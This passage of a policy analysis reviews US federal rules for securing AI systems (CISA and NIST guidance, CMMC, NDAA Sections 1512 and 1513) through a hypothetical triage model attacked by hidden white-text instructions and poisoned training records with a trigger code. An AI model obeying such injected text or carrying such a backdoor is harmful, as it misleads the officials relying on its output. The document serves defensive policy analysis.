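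Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA's main directive under the June 2026 executive order, illustrates the problem. It builds on directives from 2019 and 2021 and tells civilian agencies which flaws to fix first. According to CyberScoop, agencies must consider whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, whether the attack gives control of the system, and whether anyone is already using it. If all four apply, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. CISA cited the speed of attacks and AI's effect on the number of flaws people find, according to Inside Privacy.

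This directive therefore treats AI as a tool for attackers and covers ordinary software. It still partly protects AI systems, since they run on ordinary software. In May 2025, for instance, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting. The directive's criteria would cover a similar flaw in the triage contractor's software. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts to make sure that contractors who run systems for them can meet its deadlines.

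The triage system's weakness to white text would also score quite high on the four criteria. The public can reach the model, and a script could send a thousand doctored reports. An attacker would gain control only if the model had powerful tools, and evidence of real attacks might take time to appear. But whatever the score, the agency would have no update to install within three days. A directive that treated AI systems as targets would need a different remedy, such as removing the model's access to tools until the agency had tested it.

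### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is working on two documents that should narrow the gap. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as "log records are generated", and rates the priority of each for AI. It helps managers decide what to fund first. The second, a set of control overlays, is for the people who configure and assess systems.

In the profile's December 2025 draft, Megas and colleagues give top priority to logging, tracking where data came from, and managing a model's configuration. They also want agencies to record what happens to data in memory during training, where changes may leave no trace in the stored files. For a contractor that fine-tunes on reports from the public, these records are more useful than the low rating for patching might suggest. If somebody discovers the trigger code after training, a good record of the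 training data shows which reports contained it, who sent them, and which versions of the model learned from them.

For recovery, the draft says agencies should keep tested backups of approved model versions, clean training data and configuration files. The triage contractor could then return to the model it used before the poisoned records, if it had kept that model and knew when the poisoning began.

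NIST collected comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. It reported that participants at a workshop that month raised the profile's stability and the need for consistent terms, among other themes. The concern about stability is fair, because an agency may take a year to change its procedures and will not want to start again when the advice changes. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026.

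### The control overlays

A control overlay adjusts SP 800-53 to one kind of system. NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI systems in August 2025 and later settled on an overview and four volumes: A for predictive AI, B for generative AI, C for developers, and D for AI agents, whether they work alone or together. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, in line with the government's switch to the term "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* notes that older documents keep their original wording, so a security officer may have to search under both names.

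The triage system falls under more than one volume because it uses a generative model for a predictive task. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists classification and résumé screening as examples of predictive AI. The agency would need volumes A and B, and also D if the system sent alerts by itself. NIST intends organisations to combine the overlays.

Volume A is the furthest along. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) described how its staff match each attack in its taxonomy with controls in the catalogue, identify which of those a moderate system should already have, and tailor the controls to a use case. One use case is a model that predicts when machines will fail. The other is a recruitment tool that screens applicants' résumés and learns from later interviews and hires. The recruitment tool closely resembles the triage system, since outsiders write the input and the results feed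 back into training.

The outline works out 11 controls as examples. This is RA-05, the scanning control, in full:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation can build on its existing scanning processes and tools |
| When to scan | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk |
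| Added explanation | The attack surface differs from that of ordinary systems, so the organisation considers how to cover machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, shifting computing resources and model files |
| Related attacks in the taxonomy | Targeted poisoning and model poisoning |

The timing is an improvement because a contractor that scans its servers every week would also have to scan after retraining the model, which is when a poisoned record takes effect. But the entry names poisoning as the relevant attack without explaining what a scanner should look for in the model files. NIST cannot supply a method that researchers do not have, although it could have told agencies plainly that a clean scan is no evidence against poisoning.

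Most of the other examples change even less. Each SP 800-53 control has a requirement, sometimes with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. All 11 examples add to the discussion, but only RA-05 also fills in a blank, and none changes a requirement. An assessor checks the requirement, so a contractor could ignore most of the new text and still pass.

Some of the new text is good. NIST suggests applying least privilege by giving the training pipeline, the running model and the monitoring software separate identities, each with access only to the data and files it needs. This would prevent an attacker who took over the triage system's running model from altering the training records. NIST also extends impact analysis (CM-04) to the data pipeline and warns that small configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. A control on quality metrics,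 SA-15(01), would keep a model out of use until it met the organisation's own measures, which can include resilience to known attacks.

The entry on detecting unauthorised commands, SI-03(08), is weaker. The outline recommends examining input for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may work for a model that reads sensor data, but it is poor advice for a language model because, as David C argued, prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. An injected sentence such as "This matter has been resolved and is routine" could mislead the model, yet it contains no command for a filter to catch.

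Six of the 11 controls NIST chose as examples, including SA-15(01) and SI-03(08), are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency that applied only that baseline to the triage system would miss them. The outline lists a further 48 candidates without details. One of them, restricting input to trusted sources, would defeat the purpose of a system that takes reports from the public. Another, filtering the model's output, would be easy to apply, because a program can reject anything other than the two permitted labels. This would stop the model from leaking text through its output, but it would not catch cases where the model chose the wrong label.

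The overlays also assume a moderate-impact system, which NIST has promised to revisit. An agency whose reports concerned threats to life would need the high baseline and would have to work out for itself what the AI-specific controls should add to it.

NIST's timetable for the overlays has slipped. In January, it aimed to publish drafts of the overview and Volume A by the end of June. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports what Victoria Pillitteri, who manages security engineering and risk management at NIST, expected in May: the predictive overlay and the next profile draft in the summer, and the overlay for agents by early autumn. Slides by NIST (2026) from the same month gave a window of 2026 to early 2027 for the series. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the January outline was still the newest overlay text there. NIST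 plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

Pillitteri says NIST is releasing the volumes one at a time because agencies are already adopting AI, so it should publish quickly and revise as it learns. That is sensible, but agencies with language models have to wait longer, because the volume on generative AI comes after the one on predictive AI. Agencies that use AI agents have a similar problem, because NIST based its method on the 2025 taxonomy of attacks, and the new edition about agents is still a draft.

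Even when finished, the overlays will not bind all agencies unless OMB requires their use. NIST describes the controls in Volume A as ones that organisations tailor and apply as needed. An authorising official could already require them for the triage system, using the January outline.

### Whether AI needs its own security regime

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter of Harvard's Belfer Center proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled partly on the rules that protect payment cards. An organisation would first assess whether AI was suitable for the job, weighing its value against how easily it could be attacked, the likely damage and the alternatives. It would then have to make attacks harder and prepare a response plan. Comiter wanted regulators to make compliance mandatory for government and other high-risk uses.

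His best argument is that these attacks exploit limits in the algorithms rather than programmers' mistakes, so rules designed to find and correct mistakes will miss them. The results for scanning and repair support this argument. Seven years later, an assessor can still check every control in the moderate baseline without testing whether the triage model follows instructions written in white text.

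The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, similarly found in its 2021 final report that, with rare exceptions, people who built and fielded AI had treated its protection as an afterthought. It recommended a national AI assurance framework, under which all agencies would analyse how attackers could target their important AI systems. It also recommended dedicated teams to attack government AI in tests, and suggested that agencies share them because few people have the skills. A small agency can hire someone to run a scanner, but it is unlikely to find a specialist in backdoors. This is a strong practical argument for some separate organisation, even if the rules stay common.

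Other officials regard AI as software and want it under general rules. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued this for CISA in a 2023 post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. In NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI*, Pillitteri writes that in many respects AI needs the same controls as any other software, and that NIST's overlays should cover only what is specific to AI rather than repeat those controls. In the interview reported by Washington Technology, Pillitteri described this approach as "not a rip and replace". NIST also says that many organisations already have the staff and processes to apply SP 800-53.

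The best argument for this position is that attacks cross the division. Someone who wants the triage model's weights will probably get in through a weak password or an unpatched server. Under two regimes, the contractor might complete two sets of paperwork for the same machine, and each assessor might assume that the other had checked for these weaknesses. Separate rules could also lead the agency to spend money on defending against exotic attacks while neglecting its logs. The strong results in the copied-weights column of the comparison of controls support this position.

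Comiter's supporters can reply that a common catalogue helps only if it contains the missing requirement and someone is required to apply it. NIST proposed its overlays six years after his report, has not yet finished any, and changed no requirement in its worked examples. Their opponents can answer that a separate regime would face the same technical problem, because a regulator could order agencies to prove that their models resist poisoning but would still lack a reliable test. The European Union had a similar difficulty with Article 15.

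On balance, the controls are better placed in the general catalogue, which already binds agencies and covers the servers as well as the model. Comiter's proposal is still stronger in that it would be compulsory and would have agencies first consider whether to use AI at all, whereas the catalogue assumes they have already decided to have the system. OMB could add both features to the existing procedure by making the overlays mandatory for high-impact AI and requiring a suitability test before authorisation. For the triage system, such a test might lead the agency to keep a simple keyword rule that marks certain reports as urgent regardless of the model's output.

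### Where the procedure usually fails

Protection can fail before an agency chooses any controls, because the agency may not know that it is using AI. For example, a supplier adds an AI feature to case-management software through a routine update, and staff start using it to sort messages. Nobody records the feature in the AI office's list of use cases or the security office's list of systems, and nothing looks wrong because the agency has already authorised the software. It helps to ask suppliers to announce new AI features and to compare the two lists. Every use case should correspond to an authorised system, and the agency should explain any that does not.

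Relying on a single authorisation for a model that keeps changing is a harder mistake to spot. Suppose an official authorises the triage system in January and the contractor retrains it every month from February. By December the model has been retrained 11 times, and the assessor has examined none of the results. Federal rules call for a new review after a significant change, but the familiar examples are new operating systems or hardware, so staff may treat retraining as maintenance. The authorisation should therefore identify the exact model version by its digital fingerprint and state which tests the contractor must repeat before replacing it. A fixed set of tests and the system owner's signature would usually be enough for each monthly update, and a full reauthorisation would be excessive.

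The most common failure may be that an assessor marks a control as met because it covers the server. The contractor produces a clean scan for RA-05, a patch record for SI-02 and a matching fingerprint for SI-07. This evidence is genuine, but none of it concerns how the model behaves. The same failure occurs when an agency accepts a cloud provider's evidence for a control and forgets that the provider has never seen the fine-tuned model.

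The assessment form can prevent this by having two boxes for each control, one for the server and one for the model, its data and its instructions. For RA-05, the triage contractor might enter "weekly scan, no serious flaws" in the first box and "no method available" in the second. The authorising official would then have to decide whether to accept that risk, remove some of the model's permissions, or pay for a test with hidden text.

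## Binding defence departments and their contractors

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies, so it has to secure that AI partly through contracts. It already has a contract clause on protecting information, a list of 110 security requirements and a scheme for checking whether contractors meet them. All three are mainly about keeping information secret, but an attacker can also manipulate a model's answers without any information leaking. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI that build on the checking scheme. Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended the scheme's move to outside audits.

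### What binds a contractor now

DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the general federal purchasing rules, applies to contractors whose own computers hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) for defence work. CUI is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect, even though it is not secret. The CUI marking replaced older ones such as "for official use only", according to *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre.

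Under this clause a contractor must report cyber incidents within 72 hours and meet the requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The Pentagon uses the second revision, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups, such as access control, logging and staff training. For years contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. In early 2020 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check their claims, and the scheme now has three levels.

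| Level | Information at stake | Requirements | Who assesses | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessment | Some CUI | 110 | The contractor, every three years | In force |
| 2, outside assessment | Most CUI | The same 110 | A private assessment firm, every three years | Suspended as a general requirement |
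| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

At every level, a senior official at the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

In September 2025 the Pentagon published the rule that put CMMC into its contracts (Federal Register, 2025), and planned to apply it in phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of winning many contracts from 10 November 2026, and Phase III would have added Level 3 a year later. The whole scheme was to apply by 10 November 2028, according to *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

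### A full score with a poisoned model

Suppose the agency with the triage system is a Pentagon office whose reports contain CUI. The contractor fine-tunes the model on its own network, where it keeps the 50,000 records and copies of the weights, so SP 800-171 applies to that network. The live system, which the contractor runs on the office's behalf, normally comes under controls that the contract takes from the larger SP 800-53 catalogue. The contractor's CMMC score therefore covers the network where somebody could steal or poison the model, but not the service that officials use every day.

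Scoring starts at 110, and the assessor subtracts 5, 3 or 1 points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. A contractor can get a temporary Level 2 status with a score of 88 if its gaps are minor and it closes them within 180 days. It cannot get this status if it misses a five-point requirement.

| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Training records with an attacker's trigger code | 500 of 50,000 | None |
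| Tests the model with hidden text | Never | Before every update |
| Scans its servers for known flaws (5 points) | Yes | Not yet |
| Meets the other 109 requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 110 | 105 |
| Level 2 status | Yes | No |

Contractor B deserves to lose the points, because an unscanned server may let an intruder reach the records. But contractor A gets a perfect score even though 1% of its training data is poisoned. An honest assessor would have no reason to lower that score, because the outsiders who planted the code only sent in ordinary reports.

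NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI. It started from the moderate baseline in its general catalogue and dropped the controls it considered not directly related to confidentiality. One was SI-07, the file-integrity check that would reveal that someone had swapped the triage model's weights. The second revision also has no group of requirements on suppliers. NIST added one in the third revision in 2024, but the Pentagon still holds contractors to the second.

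Level 3 protects models somewhat better, because its 24 extra requirements include verifying the integrity of critical software and regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. A contractor could apply these two requirements to the weights file and the servers around it, but neither requires the contractor to test how the model responds to a trigger code or a hidden instruction.

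*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the annual affirmation counts as a certification to the government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false one with "reckless disregard" for the truth can owe three times the government's loss, and employees who report it can share the money. One company paid $4.6 million to settle a case over inflated scores. The Act therefore gives contractors a good reason to be honest about the 110 requirements. But contractor A's affirmation is true, so the Act gives it no reason to look for the 500 records.

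### When model weights count as CUI

The clause protects a model's weights only if they are controlled unclassified information (CUI) or reveal it. The 50,000 records were already CUI before the contractor trained on them, so nobody needs to decide their status again. The weights are a new file, and their status depends on whether the contractor made or holds them for the government, whether they fit a category that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects, and whether someone could recover protected records from them.

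Fuentes and colleagues mention three categories that could apply to technology: controlled technical information, proprietary business information and export-controlled data. Controlled technical information has a military or space application, and the Pentagon's definition includes software and data sets. The test gives different results for four kinds of model.

| Weights | CUI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
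| The public base model | No | Anyone can download it, and nobody made it for the government |
| The triage model, fine-tuned on CUI reports | Probably | The contractor made it for the government, and it may reproduce parts of the reports |
| The same model, fine-tuned only on published comments | Probably not | It contains no protected information and has no military application |
| A model trained for the Pentagon to recognise military vehicles | Very likely | It is technical information with a military use, and export controls may also apply |

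The second case is harder because a contractor could argue that weights are only numbers and that no one has extracted a report from them. The office could test this by trying to make the model repeat training records. If it recovers even one, the contractor's argument is weak, but if it recovers none, a better attack might still succeed. Megas and colleagues' advice that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data seems right here. Treating the weights as CUI adds little work on a network that already has to protect the records.

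Contractors often can't rely on the government's markings to determine whether data is controlled unclassified information (CUI). *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that companies complained about the Pentagon's "inconsistent" CUI marking and asked for clear guidance on common types of data. Model weights would be a good subject for such guidance. Until it exists, the office should state in the contract whether the fine-tuned weights are CUI. The statement should also cover old versions and backups, because an engineer can copy them as easily as the current version.

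A correct marking would require the contractor to limit access to the file and encrypt it, but would add no duty to check whether the numbers in it contain a backdoor.

### Section 1512: a policy for the department

Section 1512 of the U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI.

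The policy must address seven threats by name:

- model serialization attacks, which use malicious model files
- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- supply-chain attacks

This is much more specific than the national cyber strategy, and it clearly covers an instruction hidden in a report to the triage system. The list leaves out evasion and does not name data poisoning, although tampering or a supply-chain attack could include poisoning. The word "including" lets the Pentagon add both. The Pentagon should add evasion, because an outsider who rewords a report until the model ranks it as routine has not injected an instruction or tampered with the model.

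The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, so that systems withstand corruption and unauthorised manipulation. For the triage system, these standards may matter more than the list of threats, because an office can acknowledge prompt injection in a risk register and do nothing else. A testing standard would require someone to send the model a doctored report and record the result.

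The Pentagon's chief information officer had already issued a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI in July 2025. It adapts the department's usual risk-management steps to systems that use AI. Two months later the department announced a replacement for those steps that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. The guide helps officials tailor controls, which is weaker than the department-wide policy that Section 1512 requires the Secretary to implement.

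Congress also ordered a review, with a report due to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess how well current practices work and what risks come from both authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also identify gaps in protection against AI-specific threats, consider commercial tools that monitor models as they run, and list any further powers or money the Pentagon needs.

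*The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted three weeks before the deadline that the Pentagon had not yet given Congress this report. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the report or the policy, so a contractor may be unable to learn which gaps the department has found, even if the contractor's own system has the same ones. Congress could easily fix this by asking for a public summary.

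Section 1512 does not bind contractors by itself, so the triage contractor would have to test for prompt injection only if its contract required it.

### Section 1513: requirements for contractors

Section 1513 is meant to put such requirements into contracts. Its text, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), orders the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then amend the acquisition supplement, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

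Its definition of covered technology includes the AI system and everything involved in developing and deploying it: source code, numerical parameters "including model weights", details of methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software for evaluating trustworthiness. All of these count whether or not anyone has marked them as CUI. The definition therefore clearly covers the triage model's fine-tuned weights, its 50,000 records and the contractor's tests, which would show an attacker what the contractor looks for.

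A company is bound if it has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. This covers the triage contractor but not the developer that published the base model, which has no agreement with the Pentagon. A firm that labels data for the contractor or rents servers to it isn't bound either, because its agreement is only with the contractor. The new clause would therefore need to make contractors pass the requirements on to their subcontractors. Otherwise, the contractor could move its training records outside the rules by hiring another firm to prepare them.

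The framework has to cover insider threats, supply-chain risks such as data poisoning and counterfeit parts, adversarial tampering, and theft or accidental exposure. It also has to cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. This is wider than SP 800-171 because it protects a model against manipulation as well as disclosure. A contractual security requirement could for the first time cover Contractor A's 500 poisoned records.

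#### Which systems get the most protection

Under the framework, security must be proportional to the risk that theft of the technology or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy. The framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements should offer protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress left the number of tiers to the Pentagon, which could draw on RAND's five security levels.

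Ranking systems by risk can produce a different order from ranking them by capability. A frontier model that drafts press releases is very capable, and a thief would want its weights, but tampering with it would do limited harm. The triage model is small and built on public weights, and a company that wants to copy general abilities would have little interest in it. But if the model handled reports of threats to military bases, a backdoor that hid one of those reports could lead to deaths. A framework that ranked systems only by capability would still put the triage model near the bottom.

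The Pentagon can avoid this by rating theft and tampering separately, as federal agencies already do for confidentiality and integrity. If the triage system handles reports about threats to bases, it might be rated moderate for theft and high for tampering. Congress supports this kind of distinction in another provision, calling for requirements that are narrowly tailored to the technology and differ between developing, deploying, storing and hosting it. A company that only stores an encrypted weights file would then not have to test the model's answers, but the company that trained the model would.

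#### The cost of delay

Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. The drawbacks include delay as well as contractors' expenses. If a security review holds up the triage system for six months, officials must keep reading 10,000 reports a day without help and may find urgent ones late. The Pentagon would get the system sooner by skipping the review, but it might contain a backdoor.

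Weighing a security requirement's cost against its benefit is sensible, but the benefit is harder to measure. A contractor can put a price on six months' delay, while nobody knows the chance that an attacker has poisoned a particular model. The Secretary could therefore reject almost any requirement by pointing to a definite cost and an uncertain benefit. The law limits this a little by requiring the Pentagon to set out the trade-offs transparently. Publishing the assumed probability and harm of an attack would help by letting others dispute the numbers.

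#### No deadline for the framework

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. The Pentagon must include timelines, funding and measures of progress in its implementation plan, and it had to update the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish that update.

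Crowell & Moring also note that CMMC began with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finish. Congress passed the act in December 2019, and the first contract requirements took effect almost six years later, in November 2025. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contractors in late 2031.

| Task | Deadline | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy (1512) | 16 June 2026 | Pentagon staff; no duty to publish |
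| Update on the contractor framework (1513) | 16 June 2026 | Congressional defence committees |
| Report on gaps in AI security (1512) | 31 August 2026 | House and Senate Armed Services Committees |
| Framework and contract requirements (1513) | None | Contractors, through an amended acquisition supplement or similar action |

Contractors can best follow progress by watching for changes to the Pentagon's acquisition supplement, which the Pentagon normally publishes for comment before they take effect.

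### The NSA's task under Section 6601

Section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write guidance to help defend AI against theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). To do so, the agency must identify vulnerabilities in cybersecurity and in the AI supply chain.

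The NSA is a good choice because it knows more than most contractors about how foreign intelligence services break in. The guidance also covers "sabotage" as well as secrecy, so it could address a foreign service poisoning the triage system's base model. It isn't intended for a business owner who hides a sentence in a report, although a defence against text hidden by a foreign service would also work against text hidden by the business owner.

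Guidance isn't binding, but the Pentagon could copy the guidance's main points into the Section 1513 framework and, through it, into contracts. The Pentagon also wouldn't have to design the framework's strictest tier alone, since the NSA already sets security requirements for the national security systems that this tier should resemble.

Two other sections of the act could supply parts of the framework. Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide method for assessing AI models, including security requirements and testing procedures. Section 1534 creates a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated environments where staff can test a model without connecting it to live systems. The act also bans certain foreign AI systems from the Pentagon. Several groups are now writing rules for the same models through the policy, the contractor framework and the NSA's guidance. Unless one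 office coordinates these groups, a contractor could easily get conflicting instructions.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, less than seven months after Congress told the Pentagon to build on CMMC, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, signed memos suspending Phase II. In her memo, Davies called the scheme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026).

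The main reason was the burden on small firms. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies says compliance costs are prohibitive and drive small businesses away from defence work. Fuentes and colleagues cite a Small Business Administration figure of nearly $600,000 for an individual firm. The Pentagon's own estimates are lower, at about $105,000 for an outside assessment and $148,200 for a small firm to meet the requirements in the first year.

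By the Pentagon's figures, the suspension saves a small firm only about 41% of its first-year cost, because the firm still has to meet the 110 requirements. A larger firm, for which meeting them costs $543,400, saves about 16%. The suspension does little for a company that could not afford to meet the requirements, unless it expects that nobody will check its compliance.

Davies also said there were too few assessors to finish the work by November. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number at around 100 in May, when experts wanted thousands. Pillsbury, another law firm, cites a Pentagon estimate that outside assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses. To assess them all over three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete some 250 assessments a year, or about one every working day. GAO found that the Pentagon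 had not documented how it would deal with a shortage, so the department was partly responsible for the problem.

The suspension leaves in force the safeguarding clause, the 110 requirements, the scores, the annual affirmations and the self-assessments of Phase I. The Department of War says it will enforce compliance during the review through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. Contracting officers must remove outside-assessment requirements from open solicitations as soon as possible, but existing contracts stay binding until they are formally amended.

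Fuentes and colleagues add that the Pentagon may still choose to require an outside assessment under Phase I. That is hard to reconcile with the instruction to remove such requirements, so the Pentagon office should get legal advice before trying to keep an assessment requirement for the triage contractor.

### How far the suspension conflicts with Section 1513

The suspension does not directly violate Section 1513. Congress told the Pentagon to extend existing frameworks, "including" CMMC, to the maximum extent feasible, and CMMC still exists. Officials could add AI requirements to the self-assessment now. They could also cite the duty to consider costs as a reason for lighter checks.

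The problem lies in the framework's strictest tier, where systems need protection similar to that of national security systems. An official must authorise national security systems before use, based on an assessment, and a contractor's self-assessment doesn't offer comparable assurance. The Pentagon would have to revive Level 3, which it has suspended; send its own assessors, though it has limited staff to do so; or create another check.

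The review was a chance to solve this, but the Pentagon does not seem to have designed it with AI in mind. None of the seven questions in its request for information mentioned AI. They covered costs, which controls are effective or burdensome, commercial alternatives, self-assessment and barriers for small firms. The task force's offices handle acquisition, intelligence and security, information technology, legal matters, public affairs and relations with Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The White House and the Small Business Administration also take part, but the list includes no office dedicated to AI.

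The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses, including more than 10,000 pages of documents, and over 3,000 people attended its meetings around the country. Harper quotes Davies as saying that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. That is a modest majority, given that many respondents were companies that would have paid for the audits, and the figure comes from the official who ordered the pause.

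Davies's more interesting criticism is that CMMC measures security at one point in time, while threats change continuously. The problem is worse for models, because the models change too. An assessor who visited the triage contractor every three years would see one version of a model that the contractor retrains 36 times between visits. Davies also complained that CMMC focuses entirely on data and ignores factory machinery. It arguably ignores the behaviour of models as well, and a reform that corrected the first omission could easily correct the second.

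The task force had until 11 September to report. In late October it outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon for allegedly bypassing public rulemaking, as DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*. The firm sued a day before Davies's confirmation hearing to become national cyber director.

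The firm has a plausible case, because the Pentagon's own regulation contains the phases that the memos suspended. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, had already warned that the suspension might not survive in court. *DoD Suspends CMMC Third Party Certification, Orders 60-Day Review* (2026), a law firm's alert, argues that abolishing outside assessment would require new rulemaking, and adds that the 2020 defence act still foresees some role for it. The Pentagon can reply that it has only postponed a phase, but that reply gets weaker the longer the pause lasts.

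### The case for keeping outside audits

In comments on the proposed scheme, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, called independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for enforcing the safeguarding clause, partly on the basis of intrusions since 2017. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, made a similar argument after the suspension, writing in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this is not the moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in their work, defends outside verification but accepts that the scheme should cut unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork.

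Their best evidence is that companies do not always grade themselves correctly. The $4.6 million settlement shows that some scores are inflated, though one case cannot show how many. Fuentes and colleagues mention industry reports of outside assessors finding export-control violations that the companies did not know about. A self-assessment is unlikely to find a problem the company has already overlooked, and threatening the company with a lawsuit does not help with an honest mistake.

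The opposing argument is that assessments may not improve security enough to justify their cost. At Pillsbury's figures of $104,670 to $117,768 each, assessing 76,000 businesses would cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) warns that an unclear or expensive scheme can slow purchasing without a proportional gain in security, but also says that any workable scheme must produce meaningful security. Limiting the options to fully auditing every business or requiring no outside audits meets neither condition.

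The suspension has removed less protection for AI than it first appears. An outside assessor would have checked how well the triage contractor protects its records and weights, which is valuable, but would still have given contractor A the same 110 points. The greater loss may come later. Carrying out section 1513 will require people who can visit a contractor and verify its work, and assessment firms have little reason to hire and train them while the Pentagon may abolish their main business.

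The Pentagon could require outside assessment only for contractors whose AI is in the upper tiers for theft or tampering. This narrower rule would fit Section 1513 and address small firms' complaints. If it covered 2% of the 76,000 businesses (the 2% is invented for illustration), that would mean 1,520 assessments over three years, or about five a year for each of 100 assessors. The assessors would then have time to learn how to examine training data and test a model. Most small firms would continue to assess themselves.

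### The fiscal 2027 bill and contracts in the meantime

Congress can revisit these requirements in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. A proposed provision would create a $50 million grant programme to help small businesses and newcomers to defence work pay for outside assessments, according to Pillsbury. Fuentes and colleagues think Congress may drop it now that the assessments are on hold. The money would fully fund fewer than 500 assessments, enough for well under 1% of the affected businesses. The grants would be more useful if Congress reserved them for small AI contractors whose systems could do serious harm.

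The bill is also the obvious place to add a deadline to Section 1513, which has none. Congress could require the Pentagon to propose contract requirements by a fixed date, publish a summary of its Section 1512 report, and decide who will check the strictest tier if CMMC does not return in its old form. A deadline carries some risk, as the European Union found when it had to postpone its own requirement that AI systems resist attacks. But the Pentagon could start with requirements that contractors can already meet, such as recording where training data came from.

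In June 2026 the council that writes the general purchasing rules updated a proposal to protect CUI under all federal contracts, including those of civilian agencies, with requirements derived from SP 800-171. If the proposal becomes final, contractors across the government will have to protect CUI in much the same way. The rule would have the same weakness as SP 800-171, because a contractor could comply with it and still deliver a poisoned model.

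In the meantime, a Pentagon office can list the fine-tuned weights and training records as protected items in its contract with the triage company, require the company to record who submitted each report it trains on, and pay for each new version only if it passes a test with hidden text. The company will add the cost of these terms to its price, and a small firm may decide not to bid. The office can keep that cost down by supplying the test itself and paying for an outside assessor only when a mistake in sorting reports could do serious harm.

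## Deciding which models, data and suppliers to admit

Much of a machine-learning system comes from people who are not bound by any contract, such as the developer of the triage system's base model and the members of the public who wrote the 50,000 records used for fine-tuning. The agency can refuse such material because of its country of origin or who made it, inspect it, or accept it and limit the harm it could do.

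### Four ways to choose

Excluding models by country is easy, because a contracting officer can find out in an afternoon where a developer has its headquarters, whereas nobody can find a backdoor by inspecting billions of weights. It also addresses the risk that a government might order a company to tamper with its next model, which no test can measure. But it excludes harmless models too, and it does nothing to stop an attacker from poisoning the web pages that an American developer trains on.

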